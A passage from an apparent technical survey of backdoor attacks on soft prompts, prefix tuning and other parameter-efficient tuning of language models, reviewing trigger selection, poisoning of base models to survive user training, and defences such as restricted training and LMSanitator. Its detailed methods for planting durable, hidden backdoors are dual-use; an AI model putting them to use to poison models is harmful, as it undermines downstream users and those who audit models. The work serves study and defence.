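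An attacker may not have the victim's data, so the last tests applied a soft prompt trained on one dataset to another. When the prompt was trained on SST-2, where a review is about 20 words long, and tested on the much longer reviews from the film site IMDB, the results varied widely by model. T5 had a clean accuracy of 86.6% and an attack success rate of 97.6%. RoBERTa had a clean accuracy of 83.6%, but an attack success rate of only 31.1%. Length may be part of the reason, because a single "cf" makes up a smaller share of a longer review. It can't be the whole reason, since soft prompts trained on IMDB reviews reached attack success rates over 99% on every model.

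When the two tasks were unrelated, such as film reviews and spam, clean accuracy fell to between 18.1% and 70.3%, while attack success stayed above 83%. Du and colleagues infer that the trigger works in any meaningful text, whatever the task. But a model that gives nearly every text the target label also scores close to 100% on attack success, with or without a trigger, and an accuracy of 18.1% on a choice between two labels is what a model gets by giving almost every message the rarer label. The paper doesn't report how often clean texts received the target label in these transfers, so the high success rates may partly reflect a broken classifier. A spam filter with 18.1% accuracy would also be too unreliable for a victim to keep using.

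### BadPrompt and the problem of 32 examples

The PPT attack used tens of thousands of reviews for training, but people often turn to soft prompts because they have hardly any labelled data. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies that case. The victim sends a service provider 16 examples per class, or 32 in total for a task with two labels, and asks for a trained model.

Poison is hard to hide in such a small set. Suppose the shop has 16 positive and 16 negative reviews, and the attacker turns 8 of the negative ones into triggered samples labelled "positive". Then 24 of the 32 samples are labelled "positive", and only 8 are ordinary negative reviews. The model can get 75% of the samples right by calling everything positive. The attack would then always succeed, but the classifier would be useless, so nobody would deploy it.

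Cai and colleagues tried four older attacks on RoBERTa-large, and all four lowered clean accuracy. Two reached 100% attack success on SST-2, but with a clean accuracy of about 51%, which is about chance. Cai and colleagues confirm in their appendix that models attacked with these two methods output only the target label. The other two attacks cut clean accuracy from 93.5% to 73.8% and 62.8%.

BadPrompt addresses the problem by choosing triggers that need little training to work. It first trains a clean model and takes short word combinations from samples that already have the target label. It keeps the combinations that the clean model, given only those words, most confidently assigns to the target label. Then it compares the model's internal vector for each combination with the average vector of the samples from other classes, and drops the combinations whose vectors are too close to that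 average. A trigger that resembles ordinary samples from other classes would train the model to mislabel those samples too. With P-tuning, one of the two prompt methods tested, omitting this filter lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.2% to 77.9%.

BadPrompt also chooses a trigger for each text, because a trigger doesn't work equally well on every text. A small trained model scores 20 candidates for each text and converts the scores into probabilities. Picking a single candidate is an all-or-nothing choice that gradient descent can't adjust, so training uses a weighted blend of the candidates' vectors.

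Across five datasets and two prompt methods (P-tuning and DART, both of which put the prompt at the input), attack success ranged from 89.4% to 99.8%, and clean accuracy was at most 2.3 points below that of an unpoisoned model. Two poisoned samples were enough for more than 97% attack success on three of the datasets. These are averages over five draws of the training data, at whichever number of poisoned samples worked best. An attacker who controls training can also search for the best number. For question classification with P-tuning, the attack success rate is 90.4% in the main paper but 99.8% in the appendix, so the figures aren't entirely reliable.

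It is also unclear how much of BadPrompt's success comes from a backdoor. Its triggers for film reviews include "psychological fascinating twilight" and "extraordinary debut koury", which contain words of praise, and Cai and colleagues selected them because a clean model already classifies them as positive. Adding such a phrase to a lukewarm review might flip its label without any poisoning. Du and colleagues measured how often a trigger produces the attacker's chosen label with a clean soft prompt, but the corresponding entries in BadPrompt's results are blank.

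More seriously for the question of poisoned prefixes, BadPrompt doesn't keep the base model frozen. A note to its training objective lists the base model's parameters among those that training updates, although the paper describes attacking the prompt "instead of attacking PLMs" (pretrained language models) and the attacker starts from a clean model. The victim therefore receives a whole altered model, whose checksum wouldn't match the developer's.

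In *TrojFSP*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) made the same point and reran both attacks with RoBERTa-large frozen and 16 examples per class. On SST-2, BadPrompt had a clean accuracy of 68.0% and an attack success rate of 86.1%, and PPT had 70.5% and 90.1%. A clean soft prompt had an accuracy of 78.1%. Zheng and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, so their versions of the older ones may not be the best possible. But the clean scores still show how much freezing the weights matters, since Cai and colleagues' clean models reached 92% to 94% with the same base model and number of examples.

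### PoisonPrompt searches for the trigger as well

Du and colleagues picked "cf" and trained a soft prompt to react to it. Yao, Lou and Qin (2023), in *PoisonPrompt*, let training choose the trigger too. They write the task as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over τ of L_b(τ, φ*(τ)), where φ*(τ) is the φ that minimises L_p(φ, τ)

τ is the trigger and φ the soft prompt. The inner loss L_p covers the training of the soft prompt, on clean and triggered samples together, for a given trigger. The outer loss L_b measures how badly the model then produces the attacker's output when it sees the trigger. The best trigger depends on the soft prompt, and the best soft prompt depends on the trigger.

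Training a new soft prompt for every possible trigger would mean training thousands of them, so Yao and colleagues alternate. They train the soft prompt for a number of steps with the trigger fixed, then search for better trigger words with the soft prompt fixed. They use the gradient only to shortlist words, then keep the one with the highest measured success rate. If the gate mechanism is right, this search should tend to select words that the base model already represents distinctly, though Yao and colleagues did not check this.

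PoisonPrompt also makes the model fill the blank with a word from a separate list, rather than with a wrong label as PPT does. The list contains words to which the frozen model already gives a high probability in that position, excluding those that stand for real labels. The soft prompt then only has to raise the probability of words that were already likely.

Yao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and kept the base model frozen. They used six datasets and three models, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B, the last of which was much larger than any model in PPT or BadPrompt. Most importantly for prefixes, they tested both soft prompts with vectors only at the input and P-tuning v2, which has vectors in every layer. Attack success was between 98.88% and 100% with P-tuning v2, above 97% with input vectors, and between 90% and 100% with prompts made of real words. Clean accuracy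 fell by less than ten points in every test, and by less for soft prompts than for real words.

The P-tuning v2 runs are the most direct evidence in this early work that a prefix can hold a backdoor, because P-tuning v2 is close to prefix tuning. But all six tasks are classification tasks, and the results don't show how much the attack's success varies from run to run. Yao and colleagues also didn't test P-tuning v2 with a fixed trigger such as "cf", so an attacker who needs one particular trigger can't assume the same success.

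### From input vectors to a prefix

In a model that reads from left to right, such as GPT-2, any backdoor that fits into a soft prompt placed before the text also fits into a prefix with the same number of virtual tokens. No position in such a model can draw on a later one, so the soft prompt's keys and values in every layer are the same whatever text follows. Anyone could run the model once on the soft prompt alone, save those keys and values, and load them as a prefix. The model would then behave exactly as it did with the soft prompt.

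The argument doesn't cover PPT. In BERT, RoBERTa and the part of T5 that reads the input, every position can attend to every other, so the keys and values at the soft prompt's positions change with the text. A prefix's keys and values are fixed, so it can't reproduce those changes. The argument also fails when the soft prompt comes after the text, as in PoisonPrompt's template for input vectors. It covers one test by Zheng and colleagues, who put 20 vectors in front of the text on GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters, and reached attack success rates of 98.1% to 99.9%. A prefix with the same backdoor must therefore exist for GPT-J, although ordinary prefix training wouldn't necessarily find it.

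The two designs can behave quite differently when the attacker poisons the base model and the victim trains the prompt. *LMSanitator* tested this setup and found attack success of 99% or more in 20 of 24 cases with input vectors, but in only 19 of 48 with P-tuning v2. The victim trained P-tuning v2's additional vectors on clean data, which can weaken a backdoor in the base model, whereas in PoisonPrompt the attacker trains those vectors.

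### A trained vector stored as a word

PPT needs the clean half of its loss because the soft prompt is present in every request and must not disturb ordinary ones. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) avoid this need in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*. They freeze the model and train a single input vector that makes it produce the attacker's output. They then store this vector in the model's vocabulary table, which gives each token its starting vector, in place of the vector for a rare token. The model therefore uses the poisoned vector only when that token appears in the text. On any other text, the model's calculations are unchanged, so the attacker needs no clean data.

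Ten training samples were enough for the backdoor to work on four chat models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The trigger made the models write a fixed sentence almost word for word, with scores of 0.961 to 1.000 on ROUGE-L, where 1 means identical text. In a harder version, the models had to answer the user's question while talking like a pirate, and they did so in 84 to 99 of 100 cases. These results are useful evidence that a single vector can control a whole passage, since PPT, BadPrompt and PoisonPrompt had only shown that trained vectors can change a one-word answer.

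The backdoored models got exactly the same scores as the originals on GLUE, a collection of English language tests. The trigger in these experiments was "é", the Portuguese word for "is", so ordinary Portuguese text containing that word would have activated the backdoor.

The attack by Yang, Backes and colleagues changes the vocabulary table, which is stored in the model file, so a checksum would reveal it. They stress that the attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, but this is true only if the table doesn't count as weights. The attack also doesn't show whether a prefix can stay dormant on clean text, because a prefix is always in the context, while the vector enters it only with the trigger.

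### Prompts that change with the image

*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that a backdoor in an image classifier worked better when the prompt changed with the input than when it was fixed, especially on classes that weren't in the training data. It attacked CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the possible classes. CLIP stayed frozen, and the attack trained a small network that looks at each image and produces four vectors, which go in front of the class names at the text input only. The trigger is a pattern of noise too faint to see. Over 11 datasets, the attack succeeded 99.52% of the time on classes that were in the training data and 99.02% on classes that weren't. With four fixed vectors in place of the network, the figures were 95.31% and 2.21%. The second figure is so low because CLIP processes the image and the text in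 separate networks and compares only the results, so a fixed prompt can't interact with a trigger in the image. In a language model, the prefix and the text share the same attention layers, so a fixed prefix doesn't have this limitation.

### Later tests

Later experiments have also shown that someone who controls training can put a backdoor in a soft prompt. *Last One Standing* (2023) compared prompt tuning with LoRA on GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, using three text classification datasets. For both methods, attack success rose with the poison rate, and clean accuracy fell slightly. The lowest poison rate tested was 10%, so these experiments can't confirm that PPT's few hundred samples would be enough on such a model.

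Research on ready-made files has since moved towards LoRA, which far more people use. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data reliably puts backdoors into LoRA files. It also notes that public hubs offer hundreds of thousands of these files, and that users often merge them into a model after at most a quick check. PoisonPrompt's runs with P-tuning v2 still seem to be the closest test of backdoors in ready-made soft prompts with vectors in every layer.

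Backdoors are harder to plant when the attacker has less control over training. In federated prompt tuning, several participants train a shared soft prompt without pooling their data, so a malicious participant influences only part of the training. *ShadowFPT* (2026) compares a new attack designed for this setting with eight earlier ones. In one set of results, the new attack succeeds at least 98% of the time, while none of the earlier ones reaches 50%.

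## Whether training few parameters makes a backdoor harder to plant

In most of these early attacks, the attacker controlled the training. An attacker who only plants text depends on the victim's training to create the backdoor, and in prefix tuning that training can change only a few parameters. Some researchers argue that restrictions like this protect the victim.

### Learning the task before the trigger

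Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, studied a victim who downloads a poisoned dataset and trains RoBERTa on it. They found that clean accuracy rose before attack success did. They call the early stage of training, when the model has learned the task but not yet the trigger, moderate fitting. A victim who can keep the model in that stage gets a working classifier without much of a backdoor.

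The loss function suggests why the model learns the task before the backdoor. As in PPT, each sample pushes the model toward its training label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. Suppose p starts at 0.5 for all of the online shop's 950 honest reviews and 50 planted complaints. The honest reviews then push with a total strength of 475 and the planted ones with 25. If p later reaches 0.97 for the honest reviews and 0.03 for the planted ones, the totals become 28.5 and 48.5, so most of the remaining push comes from the planted complaints.

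The victim can stop before that point by training for fewer epochs (passes through the data) or by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Zhu and colleagues tested both with full fine-tuning. They also tested a third restriction, a narrow bottleneck in the network that generates the trained parameters, in this case LoRA's. The table shows their results, in per cent, on SST-2 film reviews with a fixed sentence as the trigger.

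| Training method | Setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10 epochs | 94.9 | 99.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 epochs | 93.0 | 87.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 epoch | 90.8 | 35.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 10 epochs, a tenth of the learning rate | 91.6 | 60.8 |
| LoRA | bottleneck of 32 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| LoRA | bottleneck of 4 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
| LoRA | bottleneck of 1 | 92.8 | 42.2 |

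All three restrictions weakened the backdoor, but none removed it, and the strongest settings lowered clean accuracy by two to four points. The restrictions never brought the success rate of another attack, which rewrote reviews in the style of the Bible, below 42%. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure and the task was sorting news by topic, fewer epochs and lower learning rates hardly helped. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such triggers are easier to learn because they change the whole text. That explanation fits the gate mechanism, since a rewritten text should differ from a clean one at many positions.

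Whether a model learns clean or poisoned samples first also varies. Earlier research found that image models fit poisoned samples faster than clean ones. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with a pretrained image model, a low learning rate and a small patch as the trigger. They think pretraining may explain the difference, because a pretrained model can already extract ordinary features. When they instead used a pattern blended into the whole image as the trigger, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate stopped the backdoor.

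Training few parameters can also keep a model from learning rare patterns that its owner wants it to learn. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news items that the model had to sort by topic. When they narrowed LoRA's bottleneck from 32 to 1, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news items. A shop that protected itself this way might get worse results on an unusual kind of complaint, even though its overall accuracy would barely change.

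### Why the bottleneck is not a small prefix

Narrowing the bottleneck gave the most striking results. With adapters, another PEFT method that inserts small networks into each layer, reducing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut attack success on SST-2 from 97.15% to 8.11% when the triggers were meaningless words. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. With LoRA and a bottleneck of 1, attack success was 11.62% at a poison rate of 10%. Both of these low attack success rates are close to what ordinary classification errors would produce. Zhu and colleagues report the same pattern for prefix tuning, with the results plotted as curves.

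But PEFT isn't safe by default. Zhu and colleagues also tested ordinary LoRA and adapters, without the bottleneck, and found that neither protected well. They argue that most PEFT methods, including prefix tuning, train few parameters but still allow too much freedom in training.

Their bottleneck works by generating all the trained parameters from a short list of numbers. For a prefix, the formula is

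φ = Proj₂(σ(Proj₁(E)))

E is a small vector. Proj₁ turns it into d numbers, where d is the width of the bottleneck. σ is a simple nonlinear function, and Proj₂ expands the d numbers to the full length of φ. Training adjusts E, Proj₁ and Proj₂ together.

The formula doesn't limit which prefixes training can reach, although Zhu and colleagues describe its use as reducing the model's capacity. With d = 1, and leaving out any added constants, it reduces to φ = s·w, where s is a single number and w is a trained list as long as φ, or 921,600 numbers for the 50-token prefix on GPT-2 small. Training can choose w freely, so it can still produce any prefix, including any poisoned one.

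The bottleneck must therefore work by changing how training moves through the possible prefixes. Each number in φ is a sum of d products, and training can adjust all of them at once, so φ probably moves less at each step with d = 1 than with d = 256. A narrow bottleneck may then act much like a low learning rate, which would explain why the two have similar effects. In the run that Zhu and colleagues tracked with the narrowest bottleneck, attack success stayed low to the end. Training the same setup for far longer would show whether the bottleneck blocks the backdoor or only delays it.

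### The LoRA defence against ProAttack

A more recent argument for the protective effect concerns ProAttack, a clean-label attack that Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*. In a clean-label attack, every planted sample keeps its correct label. ProAttack's trigger is the wording of the instruction that accompanies the text. Some positive reviews come with one question, such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?", and all other reviews come with a different one, so the model learns to link the first question with "positive". When the researchers trained all of BERT's weights, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on three datasets, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

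The research was published in 2025 as "Clean-label backdoor attack and defence" in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*, according to *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. It returned to the news in March 2026, when Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* covered it together with a defence based on LoRA.

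The defence is to train the model with LoRA at a low rank (the width of the two thin matrices). The reasoning is that a backdoor can link the trigger to the target label only if training updates all of the model's parameters. According to Help Net Security, the defence substantially reduced attack success on several datasets and also worked against clean-label versions of two other attacks. Prompt tuning and VeRA, a lighter relative of LoRA, gave similar results. Attack success rose again at higher ranks. Zhao Shuai, the first author, told the site that the right rank depends on the task and that LoRA's role as a general defence "remains limited in practice".

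Training few parameters doesn't make every backdoor hard to plant, because a single trained vector was enough in PPT. PPT used prompt tuning, one of the methods that appeared to protect against ProAttack. The results could differ because PPT's attacker, unlike ProAttack's, controlled the training and changed the labels of the planted samples.

The labels matter because a correctly labelled sample has little effect on training once the model has learned the task. If the model already gives a positive review a 0.97 probability of being positive, a poisoned copy of that review produces a training signal with a strength of only 0.03, whether or not the model has learned the trigger. A complaint labelled "positive" produces a signal close to full strength until the model learns the trigger. Clean-label attacks are therefore weaker. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text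 Classification Systems* (Gupta and Krishna, 2023) notes that they often need up to ten times as much poison as attacks that change labels.

A defence that stops a clean-label attack may therefore fail against the dishonest seller, who mislabels complaints. The researchers acknowledge that their defence needs further study against such attacks. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) poisons LoRA files with five known attacks, then tests a way to repair them. One attack requires three triggers to appear together, and another uses the ordinary phrase "Current year: 2024". Training few parameters with LoRA evidently doesn't restrict attackers to simple triggers such as "cf".

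### What happens when the user keeps training

A user who downloads a prefix may train it further on their own data. This can weaken a backdoor because the clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so the new training doesn't reinforce the backdoor's response. Further training can also change every parameter that stores the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues (2023) studied this problem from the attacker's side in *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning*. They found that poisoned PEFT modules tend to lose their backdoors when users train them further, and traced this to the attacker's training converging at different speeds on clean and poisoned data. They also showed that an attacker can make the backdoor last longer. Further training on trusted data is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not remove a backdoor. If the user has enough clean data, it is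 safer to discard the downloaded prefix and train a new one from scratch.

### Sixteen examples per class

When the training set is small, attackers can also face a different problem, which is that planting the backdoor lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Zheng and colleagues trained soft prompts of 20 vectors on RoBERTa-large with 16 film reviews per class, using a sentence structure as the trigger. A simple poisoning attack succeeded 94.1% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 56.5%, compared with 78.1% for a soft prompt trained without poisoned data.

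Most of that attack success probably wasn't due to a backdoor. SST-2 contains about as many positive as negative reviews. If the poisoned classifier still labelled 95% of the positive ones correctly, an overall accuracy of 56.5% means it labelled only about 18% of the negative ones correctly. It would then label about 82% of negative reviews "positive" without any trigger, and the trigger would add only about 12 points to the attack success rate.

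Zheng and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. One is class imbalance, which also affected the older attacks in BadPrompt's tests and gets worse with more classes. With five ratings and 16 reviews for each, poisoning half of the reviews from the other four classes adds 32 samples to the target class, which then has 48 while each of the others has 16. Poisoning fewer samples doesn't solve the problem, because attack success on SST-2 fell to 35.39% when the attacker poisoned only a tenth of the other class.

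The second reason is that the soft prompt overfits, memorising its few training samples and doing poorly on new ones. With 20 trainable vectors, the loss was 50% to 85% higher on test reviews than on training reviews. The third reason is that the poisoned soft prompt received almost the same amount of attention with the trigger as without it, so it interfered with clean reviews and had too little influence on triggered ones.

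TrojFSP, their own attack, addresses each problem. Giving less weight to the clean samples of the target class raised clean accuracy to 68.3% but lowered attack success to 81.4%. Confining the backdoor to one of the 20 vectors raised clean accuracy to 75.1% and attack success to 93.5%. Adding a training term that rewards attention to this vector only when the trigger is present raised them to 77.5% and 99.3%. The final clean accuracy was less than a percentage point below that of the clean soft prompt.

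The last step comes closest to directly testing the gate mechanism. Making the attention differ more between clean and triggered texts improved both clean accuracy and attack success, as the mechanism predicts. But the attack already succeeded 93.5% of the time without the extra term, so a trained vector may work even if the gate moves little. The test used input vectors on a model in which every position can attend to every other, and a prefix may behave differently.

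Changing fewer vectors helped the attacker. Clean accuracy was 77.5% with one poisoned vector, 75.2% with eight and 64.2% with all 20, while attack success stayed above 99% throughout. The unpoisoned vectors still performed the legitimate task, and a single vector had less capacity to memorise the samples. On this evidence, a small trainable part makes a backdoor easier to hide when data is scarce.

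A prefix may be harder to poison under these conditions. In RoBERTa-large, each virtual token of a prefix contains 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers, 48 times as many as one input vector, so a prefix could overfit more easily. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

The attacker in this work is also a service provider who trains the soft prompt and can choose which vector to poison. Someone who only plants text in the victim's dataset can't restrict the backdoor to one vector or add a term to the loss. The 16-example setting therefore offers some protection against planted text, because the simple attack either fails or breaks the classifier so badly that the owner is likely to notice.

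Zheng and colleagues also tested a defence that removes the vectors with the least influence on the task. It cut attack success from 99.3% to 40.9% on RoBERTa-large and from 99.6% to 53.1% on T5. Clean accuracy fell by just under four points on both models. The defence is incomplete because a vector's importance varies with the text, so the defender may remove the wrong ones.

### How much more the attacker needs

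Low capacity doesn't block backdoors, since a single vector can hold one. But the evidence indicates that under tighter restrictions, an attacker needs more poisoned data, more trainable vectors or a more conspicuous trigger.

Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest data on poison rates, using LoRA with the narrowest bottleneck on SST-2. When the trigger was a sentence structure, raising the poison rate from 10% to 20% increased attack success from 42.1% to 65.9%. When the triggers were meaningless words, raising it from 2.5% to 12.5% increased attack success only from 10.2% to 14.5%. Within that range, the restriction nearly blocked attacks that used word triggers. It may fail at higher rates, but an owner is also more likely to notice poison that makes up a fifth of the dataset.

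PPT's results suggest that adding soft-prompt vectors can partly, though not reliably, make up for having few poisoned examples. But in PPT the attacker trained the soft prompts, and only for classification. Jiang and colleagues varied prefix length and compared prefix tuning with full fine-tuning, and their experiments are more relevant to a victim who trains a text generator on poisoned data.

Stopping early and using a low learning rate are therefore better supported as precautions against backdoors than prefix tuning itself. Neither helps against a ready-made prefix, because the attacker controls how it is trained.

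Training few parameters can even be a disadvantage if the base model is already poisoned, as Zhao and colleagues showed by comparing it with full fine-tuning. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) proves that a LoRA update must exceed a certain strength to outweigh the model's response to the trigger. Training that is too weak to plant a backdoor may therefore also be too weak to override one already in the base model.

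## Backdoors in the frozen model that outlast prefix tuning

A user who trains a prefix on clean data can still end up with a backdoored system if someone poisoned the base model before the user downloaded it. The prefix itself contains nothing malicious, so detectors that inspect trained parameters, such as those for LoRA files, have nothing to find. *LMSanitator* argues that this is a more realistic threat than a poisoned soft prompt, because users can easily train their own soft prompts but usually have to download the base model. Poisoning a base model can also take little compute. In the paper's experiments, poisoning a copy of RoBERTa-base took less than 25 minutes on one graphics card.

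### Triggers tied to a fixed output

An attacker who publishes a base model often doesn't know what people will use it for, so they can't train it to answer "positive" whenever "cf" appears. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, linked each trigger to a fixed output vector instead of a label. They attacked RoBERTa-large, which fills in blanks in a text. Before it picks a word, the model computes a vector of 1,024 numbers at the blank. Xu and colleagues trained the model further so that this vector was always nearly the same when a given trigger was present, whatever the rest of the text. The loss for the backdoor is

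L_B = average of ‖F(x, tᵢ; θ) − vᵢ‖

F is the vector at the blank when the text x contains the trigger tᵢ, and vᵢ is the vector chosen for that trigger. The average runs over all training sentences and six triggers. Xu and colleagues added the ordinary loss for filling in blanks, which keeps the model useful on clean text.

The victim's training then gives each vᵢ a label by accident. The system learns from clean reviews which output vectors correspond to "positive" and which to "negative". None of the reviews contains a trigger, so training doesn't discourage the model from producing vᵢ. When "cf" later appears, the model produces its vector, and the system gives whatever label that vector falls under. The attacker can find out which label by sending a few test messages.

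Xu and colleagues chose the six vectors so that any two are either perpendicular or exact opposites. Opposites help the attacker reach both labels. Suppose a classifier multiplies the output vector v by trained weights w and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. If w·v is 3, then w·(−v) is −3, so one trigger of the pair gives "positive" and the other "negative". Real classifiers often add constants and further steps, so opposite vectors aren't guaranteed to give opposite labels.

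The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on average across six datasets, including ones on fake news and hate speech. This measure is generous because it counts a success if any of the six triggers changes a correct answer. Clean accuracy on fake reviews fell from 85.9% to 83.8%.

These experiments used handwritten prompts, and the victim's training updated every weight in the base model instead of freezing it. But the training used only 16 examples per class on most datasets, so it probably changed the model very little. *LMSanitator* applied the same attack to frozen models with trained input vectors, and it nearly always worked. The paper also showed that backdoors gradually fade under full fine-tuning as the training set grows, but persist under prompt tuning.

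However, a phrase that changes a model's answers isn't proof of poisoning. Xu and colleagues also searched for triggers in the original RoBERTa-large, which nobody had tampered with, and found scraps of web-page text, such as "Videos Loading Replay", that had a similar effect. The best set of five-token phrases changed 49.9% of correct answers on average.

### How much of the backdoor each method leaves

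Zhao and colleagues, whose LLaMA result showed how much better backdoors survive PEFT than full fine-tuning, made the most systematic comparison of tuning methods. They used IMDB film reviews to plant backdoors with a fixed target label, then trained the models on clean reviews from SST-2. The table shows the attack success rate (%) after the clean training, averaged over three triggers: a rare word, a sentence and a sentence structure.

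| Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.3 | 93.0 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 91.6 |
| RoBERTa | 27.2 | 86.0 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA | 31.7 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 95.7 | no figure |

Every PEFT method left more of the backdoor in place than full fine-tuning did. P-tuning v2, the closest of them to prefix tuning, weakened it considerably on RoBERTa but hardly at all on BERT. The paper's text gives a success rate of 100% for P-tuning v2 on LLaMA with the sentence trigger, but the detailed results contain no figures for that combination, so they don't show how a prefix-like method would do on LLaMA, the largest of the three models.

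The backdoor survived tuning better when the attacker had the victim's own dataset. When the attacker used SST-2 reviews instead of IMDB reviews, average attack success on RoBERTa after P-tuning v2 rose from 58.8% to 90.7%. Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. On a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the word and sentence triggers still worked at least 98% of the time after full fine-tuning updated every weight.

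In *LMSanitator*, backdoors also survived P-tuning v2 less often than they survived tuning of the input vectors. Some of that difference may come from the attacks, because *LMSanitator* used Xu and colleagues' attack on the input vectors and two others, POR and NeuBA, on P-tuning v2. Zhao and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they used the same attacks on every method.

In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) tested prefix tuning itself, using 30 virtual tokens on RoBERTa-base. The POR and NeuBA attacks, which also link triggers to fixed output vectors, succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on film reviews, news topics and offensive posts. Training an ordinary prefix on clean data evidently does not reliably protect against these attacks.

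### Poisoning that anticipates the user's training

An attacker who knows the victim's task can prepare the base model for the training it will go through. Hong and Wang (2023), in *PETA*, do this by solving one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of L_atk(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) is the φ that minimises L_peft(θ, φ)

The inner problem simulates the victim's training of the added parameters φ on clean data. The outer problem is to adjust the base model's weights θ so that the trigger still works after this training and clean accuracy stays high. PoisonPrompt has the same nested structure, but its outer problem is to find trigger words. Hong and Wang also alternate between the two problems, then discard φ and publish only the model.

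The attack experiments covered LoRA and adapters on RoBERTa-base, but not prefix tuning. The trigger was a rewrite of the text in the style of the Bible. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| What the attacker does | LoRA, offensive posts | LoRA, news | Adapters, offensive posts | Adapters, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons the victim's training data | 86.0 | 98.9 | 78.0 | 98.8 |
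| Poisons the base model without imitating the victim | 81.6 | 99.6 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| PETA, imitating the victim's method | 87.2 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 99.9 |
| PETA, imitating the other method | 96.3 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 99.8 |

Imitating the victim's tuning method made the attack more successful on offensive posts, but it could add little on news, where the attack already succeeded almost every time. The attacker didn't need to know which method the victim would use. When the victim used LoRA, imitating a different method even worked better than imitating LoRA, so differences of several points may not mean much. The attack also carried over between a set of news articles and a set of tweets, both sorted by topic, with success rates of 98.8% and 100%.

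The results on offensive posts may overstate the backdoor's strength. The target label was "not offensive", and a paraphrase in biblical style could remove the insult from a post. A model without a backdoor might then also call the post harmless, and Hong and Wang don't report how often a clean model did so. The tests that switched between news and tweets don't have this problem, because their triggers were rare words such as "cf" and a clean model gave the target label to less than 5% of the triggered texts.

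### Recognising triggered texts by the model's confidence

Defenders can also use a strong link between a trigger and a label, as Zhao and colleagues do to detect triggered texts when they reach the system. The user trains a second set of PEFT parameters on the same base model, but with random labels. Because these labels are unrelated to the reviews, the model learns to give each of two labels a probability of about 50% on clean text. The random-label training never includes the trigger, so the link between trigger and label remains in the frozen weights. A triggered review still gets a high probability, perhaps 98%, for the attacker's label. The defence rejects any text that gets a label probability above a threshold, usually 70%.

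On RoBERTa after P-tuning v2, the defence reduced attack success from 43.8% to 0% for the word trigger, from 66.3% to 0.1% for the sentence trigger and from 66.4% to 7.5% for the sentence-structure trigger. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The defence was weaker on BERT, where the three attacks still succeeded 7.3%, 16.1% and 33.9% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by between two and six points. On LLaMA with prompt tuning, half of the texts with the sentence-structure trigger got past the defence. It also requires a second prediction for every text, which adds computation.

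This defence has a more basic weakness against triggers that were never tied to a label. Nothing in the random-label training should make the model confident in response to one of Xu and colleagues' fixed vectors. Kim and colleagues tested the defence with prefix tuning against POR, NeuBA and a third attack, BadPre, on three datasets each. It stopped POR on film reviews and news, but in the other seven cases at least one of the six triggers still worked almost as often as before.

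### Searching for the trigger's signature

*LMSanitator* describes a defence designed for these fixed vectors. It detects a trigger by searching for the unusual output that the trigger causes, rather than for the unknown trigger word itself.

The search relies on two properties of the backdoor. A trigger moves the model's output much further than an ordinary word does, and it moves the outputs of different texts to almost the same point. The defender inserts seven trainable vectors into clean sentences and adjusts them until they have both effects. If this succeeds, the model probably has a backdoor. The search then restarts from other values, with a penalty for returning to a signature already found. The search needs about 2,000 clean sentences and no knowledge of the triggers or the user's task.

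In a test on 480 poisoned and 480 clean models, the method missed 40 of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 29 of the clean ones. Of the 40 misses, 27 were versions of RoBERTa-large, on which the search often failed to find a solution. This is a concern because today's models are far larger. A longer search found 239 of 252 signatures in another set of poisoned models, and 11 of the 12 signatures in two backdoored models that the researchers behind NeuBA had published on Hugging Face.

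A user who wants to keep a poisoned model can check for the signatures while the system runs. The defence compares each output vector with the signatures, looking only at whether each number is positive or negative. On a model whose vectors have 768 numbers, an unrelated output would match a signature in about 384 places by chance, and the defence raises an alarm above 614 matches, or 80%. It then removes words from the text, one group at a time, until the signature disappears, and classifies what is left.

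This works because the base model is frozen, so a signature found in the downloaded model stays mostly unchanged and is still useful after prompt tuning. The defence was less reliable with P-tuning v2, which changes the output more than input vectors do. On one task with five possible ratings, NeuBA still succeeded 37.1% of the time on BERT-base, down from 81.0%. Overall, attack success fell below 5% in 50 of 72 experiments.

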